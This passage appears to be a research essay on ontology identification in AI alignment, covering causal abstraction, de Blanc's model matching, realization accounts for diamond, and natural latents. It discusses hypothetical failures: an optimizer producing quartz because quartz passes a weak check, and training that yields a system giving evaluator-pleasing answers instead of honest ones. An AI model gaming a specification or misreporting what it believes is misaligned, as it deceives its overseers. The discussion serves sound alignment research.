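$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i)\big).$$

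Here $M_L$ and $M_H$ are the detailed and coarse models, $u$ is the setting of the background conditions, $i$ is an intervention, and $\tau_U$ and $\omega_\tau$ translate the background conditions and the intervention. In the voting example, running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models, so the translation is easy. But an intervention that makes the third voter vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, which contains only group totals.

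Whether a coarse model counts as an abstraction therefore depends on which interventions we allow. Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and its coarse model keeps only the kinetic and potential energy. If we set only the mass, the velocity and height could still be anything, so every combination of energies remains possible. Under their definition, this intervention counts as doing nothing in the coarse model. Yet doubling the mass of a particular moving object doubles both its energies. The condition fails, and Beckers and Halpern restore it by disallowing interventions that set the mass alone. If an agent keeps learning new ways to act on matter, a new kind of intervention could invalidate an abstraction that used to work.

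Beckers and Halpern developed their definition of abstraction partly because an earlier one was too permissive. The earlier definition allowed two unrelated models to be abstractions of each other if each had only one possible background setting and nobody intervened. They write that an abstraction ignores "inessential differences", and concede that what counts as inessential is partly subjective and may depend on the application.

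The stricter definition still leaves a good deal of freedom. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a variable with four values becomes a pair of variables with two values each. The map sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 to (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The paired model satisfies the definition for the four interventions that set the original variable, as would a model using any other assignment of the four values to the four pairs. The definition alone therefore can't determine which pair of variables, if any, corresponds to something we care about.

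Researchers often try to show that a trained neural network carries out a certain algorithm by mapping the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. They then alter the internal states and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any deep neural network perfectly if there are no restrictions on the map. In experiments on two standard tasks, the match was almost perfect even for untrained networks with random settings.

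In the paper's experiments, such maps also worked on new data, which suggests that they did not merely memorize the data used to fit them. The paper acknowledges, however, that the proof may describe a form of overfitting. It recommends requiring a linear map if there is reason to think that the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers may have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

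*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some neuroscientists think allowing arbitrary linear maps permits too much, while others think restricting maps to linear ones may exclude too much. For example, small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols stored them in a clearly nonlinear form. The paper connects the choice of map to which operations on the detailed system can count as evidence for an abstraction.

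The proof is about neural networks and depends on assumptions about them, so it doesn't show that an agent could find diamond anywhere in a new model of physics. But it does give a reason not to accept a translation merely because the causal relations match. An agent that can choose any map might find a variable that behaves like the amount of diamond but is a very complicated function of something else. To rule this out, the agent would have to restrict the map, for example by preferring simple ones, and it would need a reason for that restriction too.

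### How similar do the effects have to be?

Exact equality of effects is too much to ask of real stones, so in practice researchers look for similarity. The algorithm of Chalupka and colleagues, for instance, merges clusters of states whose effects are similar. The difficulty with this shows up in an invented example with only one outcome. Suppose that three microscopic states scratch glass with different probabilities when someone presses them against it:

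$$s_1: 0.95, \quad s_2: 0.90, \quad s_3: 0.85.$$

If we count two states as having the same power when their probabilities differ by at most 0.06, then $s_1$ has the same power as $s_2$, and $s_2$ has the same power as $s_3$. But $s_1$ and $s_3$ differ by 0.10, so they don't have the same power. Two things that are the same as a third must be the same as each other, so this threshold can define only similarity. We need a further rule to sort similar states into groups, and different rules give different groups.

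| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Join any two states within 0.06, directly or through others | $\{s_1, s_2, s_3\}$ |
| Require every pair in a group to be within 0.06 | $\{s_1, s_2\}$ and $\{s_3\}$, or $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2, s_3\}$ |
| Admit states that scratch with probability at least 0.88 | $s_1$ and $s_2$ qualify, $s_3$ does not |
| Join states whose failure rates differ by a factor of at most 1.6 | $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2, s_3\}$ |

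Joining states through others can absurdly group a state that almost always scratches glass with one that hardly ever does, as it would if there were 19 states with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on down to 0.05. Requiring every pair to be similar avoids this, but it permits two groupings of the three states and gives no reason to prefer either. The last rule uses the same data, but compares how often the states *fail* to scratch glass. The failure rates are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so $s_2$ fails twice as often as $s_1$, while $s_3$ fails only one and a half times as often as $s_2$.

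Researchers also measure how far a coarse model is from agreeing with a detailed one. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) discusses a type of abstraction that permits any map that reaches every coarse state. The abstraction's error is the largest distance between the result of intervening and then summarizing and the result of summarizing and then intervening. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also derives an error measure from the requirement that the two models agree.

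Such measures quantify the error that a grouping introduces. If a coarse model treats all three states as one kind of stone that scratches glass with probability 0.90, it is wrong by at most 0.05. If it groups $s_1$ with $s_2$ and assigns them 0.925, the largest error is 0.025, as it is if it groups $s_2$ with $s_3$ and assigns them 0.875. An agent that accepts errors of up to 0.05 can use a single group. An agent that accepts errors of only 0.03 can use either pair, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

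Adding another outcome can change the groups again. Suppose the states survive a hammer blow with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. If states must be within 0.06 of each other on both outcomes, $s_1$ no longer belongs with $s_2$, and $s_2$ and $s_3$ form the only pair. Whether this outcome should count depends on what the stones are for.

A causal model therefore determines which states belong together only after someone has chosen the outcome variables, the permitted interventions, the tolerance and a rule for applying that tolerance. People often have good reasons for these choices. A glazier who can afford to spoil one cut in eight has a reason to accept $s_1$ and $s_2$ and reject $s_3$. But that reason comes from the price of glass and the glazier's purposes, and an agent couldn't discover it by measuring more precisely how often each stone leaves a scratch.

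## Applying the accounts when a valued category is carried into a new world model

An agent might avoid questions about realizers by looking for the best overall match between the states of its new model and those of its old one, and valuing each new state as much as the old states it matches. De Blanc worked out a method of this kind and tried it on a very small example.

### Matching whole models

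His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of each new state given the previous one, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation given the new state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The match consists of two maps. The map $\phi$ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The other map goes from old states to new ones, and de Blanc writes it $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model predict like the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, for example, the agent can translate the current state into the old model, work out the result there and translate it back. The agent chooses the maps that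 minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the columns of the matrices, and it measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which seems to be a slip because the matrices' dimensions would not match and the surrounding text describes the terms given here. The translated utility function is $U \circ \phi$, so a new state's utility is the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability.

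In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search sometimes got stuck at inferior solutions, so he reported the best of ten runs. The last column below, which is not in his paper, applies his map to an agent whose goal was the second cell from the left.

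| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, which is the intuitive answer. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. That is true of the old cells, but the new middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276, because four cells can't represent five positions separately.

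The method needs no list of causal powers, but it takes no account of why the old states were valuable. For example, an agent using it would probably give diamond made of carbon-14 almost the full utility of diamond, even if the programmers had wanted diamond because it lasts. A carbon-14 atom has only about four chances in a trillion of decaying in any one second, so the behaviour of the old model's everlasting diamond would match that of carbon-14 diamond almost perfectly from one step to the next.

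De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally impractical for large models. He expected old and new models to match reasonably well because both describe the same reality. A recent result in Cifuentes (2026), *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, suggests that this can fail. Like de Blanc's, the models in that paper have hidden states, actions and observations. A homomorphism maps one model's states to another's while preserving the probabilities of what happens next. For example, suppose a two-state system alternates between outputting 0 and 1 unless the agent tells it to pause. A four-state system that behaves the same way maps onto it by merging its states in pairs. But Cifuentes proves that, for some simple patterns of behaviour, two models can make exactly the same predictions without having even an approximate homomorphism between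 them. De Blanc's maps can divide a state between several others, so the proof may not apply to them directly.

Restricting the models makes them easier to compare. In a predictive model, for example, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Cifuentes shows that, under some further conditions, predictive models with similar behaviour have simplest versions that approximately match. De Blanc's agent could therefore reduce both of its models to their simplest versions before comparing them. However, the simplest predictive model merges all histories that lead to the same expectations about future observations. It would merge a history in which a couple keeps its wedding ring with one in which somebody swaps the ring for a perfect replica, unless a record of the swap could still turn up.

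### Giving the old utility to realizers

The accounts of realization suggest a different way to translate a utility function. The procedure below is new and does not come from any of the works discussed here. The University of Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) touches on the subject by listing multiple realizability among the problems that arise when a model's level of detail changes.

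1. List what things in the valued category can do, according to the old model.
2. Use one of the accounts to decide which configurations in the new model realize a property with those powers.
3. Measure how much of the new world consists of such configurations, and assign it the utility that the old function gave to that amount of the category.

If the old utility function was $u$(amount of diamond), the new one is

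$$U_1(w) = u\big(m_A(w)\big),$$

where $m_A(w)$ is the amount of matter in world $w$ that belongs to the realizer set under account $A$. The agent only has to find diamond and the things that diamond's powers mention, such as glass, and it can leave the rest of the two models unmatched. In return it needs a list of powers, which the old formula about carbon atoms with four bonds does not contain.

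The last step also involves an implicit choice about how to measure the amount of diamond. In the old model all carbon atoms were alike, so counting them and weighing them gave equivalent measures. In the new model the two measures differ, because a carbon-14 atom weighs about a sixth more than a carbon-12 atom. An agent that admitted both isotopes and went by weight would get more utility per atom from radioactive carbon-14. An account of realization does not determine which measure continues the old one.

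### Three crystals

Suppose the agent is considering a diamond made of carbon-12, a diamond made of carbon-14 and a crystal of cubic boron nitride. All three can scratch glass, but the carbon-14 diamond slowly turns into nitrogen, and cubic boron nitride contains no carbon. The table shows which qualify under different lists of powers.

| Powers on the list | Carbon-12 diamond | Carbon-14 diamond | Cubic boron nitride |
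|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch glass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scratch glass and burn to carbon dioxide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scratch glass now and in a million years | Yes | No | Yes |
| All of the above | Yes | No | No |

The classification of carbon-14 depends on whether lasting unchanged is one of the listed powers, and that of boron nitride depends on whether the programmers valued diamond or only hardness.

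All three accounts give the same answers as the table, but for different reasons. On the subset account, the carbon-14 diamond fails the last two tests because it lacks a power on the list. On the role-filling account, it fails them because it is in a kind of state that doesn't do what the role requires. The dimensioned account adds the explanation that the lattice makes the stone hard but the extra neutrons make its nuclei unstable.

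The accounts can disagree if the category's origins matter. Suppose part of diamond's role is that it typically forms deep in the Earth. Natural diamonds are typically more than a billion years old, so any carbon-14 in them decayed long ago. The carbon-14 diamond, like the stone grown from gas, therefore fills the role only if the agent describes its state broadly, as having a diamond lattice. Under the other two accounts, a list of forward-looking powers gives the same answer however the agent describes the state.

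The programmers might prefer to describe the structure of diamond and have the agent search its new model for a match. They could describe a carbon atom as having six parts of each of three kinds, and diamond as a network in which each atom bonds to four others at the corners of a tetrahedron. The agent could find protons, neutrons and electrons this way without knowing their names. But the description fits only carbon-12. Without knowing that isotopes exist, the programmers would have excluded carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, and carbon-13, which has seven and makes up about 1% of the carbon in ordinary diamonds.

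Mistakes like this matter more for an agent that makes things than for one that sorts them. If the list contained only the power to scratch glass, a jeweller's sorting machine would occasionally misclassify a piece of quartz. An agent trying to produce as much as possible would look for the thing that is easiest to make and still passes, so it might make only quartz.

### When the old model was false

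The table assumes the old model was right about what diamond can do. If the agent treats having no parts as essential to carbon, all three accounts face the same problem as the role-filling account, and nothing in the new model qualifies. The dimensioned account could not apply even in principle, because an arrangement of parts cannot realize the property of having no parts.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on AI alignment, describes what might happen if an agent couldn't give up its old model. Its example is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal quantum effects, the agent's simplest hypothesis is that an enormous computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent sees. The agent would then try to increase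 the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the simulation. The article does not predict how it would behave as a result.

An agent that can accept the new physics needs a rule for near-realization, such as Lewis's, to avoid concluding that there is no diamond. A natural rule is to choose whatever violates the fewest old beliefs. Suppose the programmers believed that carbon atoms have no parts, that each can bond to four others, and that they burn to a gas that turns limewater cloudy. A nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, violates only the first belief. An electron has no known parts but violates the other two, so the rule correctly selects the nucleus with its surrounding electrons.

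But the result depends on how the programmers wrote down their beliefs. They could have divided the first one into three: that carbon atoms have no parts, that nothing can break them, and that they are all exactly alike. The nucleus and its electrons together would then violate three beliefs and the electron still only two, so an agent following the rule would value electrons. To avoid this, the programmers would have to say which beliefs mattered to them.

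Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* suggests that one way to find out is to ask what people would have valued if they had always known the truth. Programmers who had grown up knowing about nuclei would presumably still have asked for diamond, so the agent can drop the belief that carbon is indivisible. This seems a better guide than counting beliefs. However, the agent has to learn the answer from the programmers, because its new physics doesn't supply it.

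The article's main example is heat. Suppose people value warmth in the world around them for its own sake, then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair that warmth doesn't exist, or conclude that they have learned what it is made of. The article recommends the second response. If $X$ turns out to consist of $Y$, then by default $Y$ should inherit $X$'s place in the utility function.

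This default applies once the agent knows what $X$ consists of. An account of realization could help the agent find that out first. The dimensioned account suits the example, since the motion of particles explains why heat melts ice and passes from hotter things to colder ones.

Arbital presents the default as advice about what to value and acknowledges that logic does not compel anyone to follow it. A being that had lost all concern for warmth would be consistent, as would one that valued the motion of particles. The argument is meant for people who are still confused and would rather not end up valuing nothing. It is persuasive for people, but an agent whose utility function literally refers to indivisible carbon may not be confused. Such an agent has no reason of its own to adopt the default, so its designers would have to build the rule in before it discovers nuclei.

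The article also discusses a harder case, in which people had valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chilli peppers as a single kind of warmth. By default both keep their value, but learning how different they are might reasonably change how people feel about them. If the only power required for warmth is producing a burning sensation, both qualify, but adding the power to melt ice excludes the pepper. Comparing mechanisms would not settle the matter, because capsaicin, the compound that makes peppers hot, activates a nerve receptor that also responds to high temperatures. Whether that shared mechanism is enough depends on what people wanted from warmth.

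### Does redrawing a category decide a question of value?

Arbital's article on ontology identification argues that redefining a valued category, such as persons, in terms of its parts can amount to deciding what to value. For someone who thinks of people as indivisible wholes, a chimpanzee is neither a typical person nor a typical non-person. Once they learn that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, they have to decide whether the category covers creatures that have some of these and lack others. According to the article, chimpanzees have brains organized like ours but with smaller frontal cortices, and they can reason about means and ends and feel empathy but have no recursive language. People could agree on these facts and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees.

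The accounts of realization do not settle whether chimpanzees are persons. Chimpanzees qualify if the list of a person's powers contains just planning and empathy. Adding the use of recursive language excludes them, but it also excludes newborn babies. Anyone who objects to excluding babies or to including chimpanzees relies on a view about who matters. Arbital compares the case to an agent deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon when making diamonds.

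The argument is convincing for cases like these, but it doesn't show that every translation is a new decision about values. Hardly anyone who wanted diamond would stop counting an ordinary stone as diamond after learning that its atoms have nuclei. Arbital itself suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the classification of borderline cases. The formal part would include working out how to redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and how to recognize borderline cases so that the agent can ask about them.

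### Settling the clear cases and flagging the rest

One way to do this is to keep several lists of powers instead of choosing one. This is again a construction made for the purpose. Let $\mathcal{L}$ contain every list that fits what the programmers have said. The agent accepts a configuration if it passes on all of the lists, rejects it if it fails on all of them, and flags it otherwise. With the subset account, the accepted configurations are

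$$\bigcap_{L \in \mathcal{L}} R(L) = R\Big(\bigcup_{L \in \mathcal{L}} L\Big),$$

so to be accepted, a configuration must have every power that appears on any list.

Suppose one list contains the powers to scratch glass and to burn to carbon dioxide, and another adds lasting a million years. The agent then accepts the carbon-12 diamond, rejects boron nitride and flags the carbon-14 diamond. It loses almost nothing by making only carbon-12 diamonds until someone decides whether carbon-14 diamonds count. Chimpanzees are a harder case because they already exist, so the agent has to treat them somehow while it waits.

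The agent could then ask the programmers, but it would have to be able to find them. Arbital points out that if the agent's definition of a programmer also refers to carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it will have the same problem finding the programmers.

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether an agent could learn by itself where to stop. Some considered an automatic method that learns from questions people can easily answer, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. They required it never to answer "yes" wrongly, and to answer "yes" correctly in at least one case beyond the easy ones. People could then add the new cases to the easy ones and run the method again. If it kept succeeding, it would eventually answer every question correctly, including questions about situations so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe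 them. These researchers argued that revising a concept well requires knowing what people want from it. They could not see how the method would get that knowledge from original examples that contained only plain facts, and they suspected, without a formal proof, that no such method is possible.

Critics replied that the argument assumes a true decision boundary, a line that divides every possible case into "yes" and "no". Human concepts may not have one. If someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. A method could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and an agent could choose plans with clear outcomes. Another critic pointed out that the argument began by excluding ambiguous cases and later required the method to classify them.

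The researchers' best response was that a method must understand people's values to recognize which cases are ambiguous. Suppose a surgical robot turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because its body could no longer use ordinary food. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference that anyone cares about. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness would not think to warn the robot.

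The mirror-image dog shows that a useful method needs more than a set of examples, though the critics seem right that it doesn't need an answer for every case. A list of powers could supply some of what is missing. If the list for a healthy dog includes the ability to live on dog food, the mirror-image dog fails, even if the people who wrote it didn't know about handedness. The information about values then comes from whoever decided to include eating.

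Training on correct answers would not solve the problem by itself. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider training an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. They assume an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. They prove that if the training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would give, instead of an honest one. Both would score perfectly in training. A system trained to recognize clear cases of diamond could likewise learn to recognize what people would call diamond, including convincing fakes.

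Their proof assumes that the system and its developers have the same variables in their models. They leave mismatches to later work, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. An agent that no longer believes in indivisible carbon faces this question if someone asks how much indivisible carbon there is.

### Concepts that survive a change of model

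A different approach is to look for concepts that any good model must be able to express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The agents may use different hidden variables, but each agent's variables must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once we know the variables, learning about one part gives us no further information about the other.

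Alice wants to be sure that her variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's variables, whatever those turn out to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure if and only if $\Lambda$ also satisfies a redundancy condition, that either part is enough to determine it. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent:

$$X_1 \perp X_2 \mid \Lambda \quad \text{and} \quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

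The idea of the proof is that if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each reveal $\Lambda$, then $\Lambda$ is part of the information they share, all of which Bob's variables must contain. Conversely, Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his hidden variable, so Alice is safe only if each of them would reveal $\Lambda$.

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, but the theorems also hold approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most tosses were heads. Another 1,000 tosses would almost always give the same answer. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a fair toss.

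Wentworth and Lorell's example of temperature is close to de Blanc's. In a gas at equilibrium, we can infer the temperature from any moderately large portion, and once we know the temperature, knowing the details of one portion barely helps us predict those of a distant one. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and a quantum model that accounts for what the portions have in common must be able to express it. The same reasoning should apply to a gas and a solid in equilibrium with each other, although they don't discuss that case. The agent could infer the shared temperature from either one, so it could recognize one quantity in both despite its different realizers.

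The natural latents criterion concerns the information that parts of the world carry, whereas the accounts of realization concern what things can cause. This gives the criterion an advantage when the old model was false. Alice may wrongly believe that carbon atoms are indivisible, but Bob can still express her variable as long as it meets the criterion's conditions and her predictions about the chosen observables are right.

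Applied to diamond, however, the criterion admits too many categories. This application is an inference from the theorems. Two small pieces of a stone each reveal its lattice, isotopes and temperature. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent contains everything that each part reveals on its own, so a natural latent for the two pieces would distinguish a carbon-12 diamond from a carbon-14 one, and a warm stone from a cold one. Whether the stone is diamond is a function of this latent, so Bob's model can express that category. But it can equally express "diamond made of carbon-12" and "diamond or boron nitride". The theorem guarantees that the agent can translate the category, but does not determine which of these the programmers valued.

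The agent must also choose the observables. If they include the clicks of a Geiger counter, the old model predicts them wrongly for a carbon-14 stone, which violates the assumption that both models make the same predictions. If the agent leaves out the clicks and everything else that depends on the isotope, the two diamonds look the same. Choosing observables therefore raises much the same question as choosing powers for the list.

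Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced informally in *Condensation*, has similar aims but allows concepts to form a hierarchy. In an example from *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, the data are 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. A good condensation has one variable for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the shape that all the clusters share. If two models score perfectly on the theory's measure, each variable, together with those above it in the hierarchy, is a function of its counterparts in the other model. A hierarchy like this could suit diamond better than a single natural latent does, with diamond as a group and its isotopes as clusters within it. The agent would still need to know which level its utility function was about. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that both theories also assume at the outset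 that the agents agree about a few given variables.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows the boundaries of concepts to change, because concepts have often split, merged or changed their boundaries in the history of inquiry. It treats a way of dividing up experience as natural if the division introduces little redundant description. This criterion doesn't mention causal powers either. It may describe how an agent's concepts should develop as the agent learns. But an agent that used the criterion to define what it valued might change what counted as diamond by making enough unusual stones, as it could under Towl's proposal about powers that tend to occur together.
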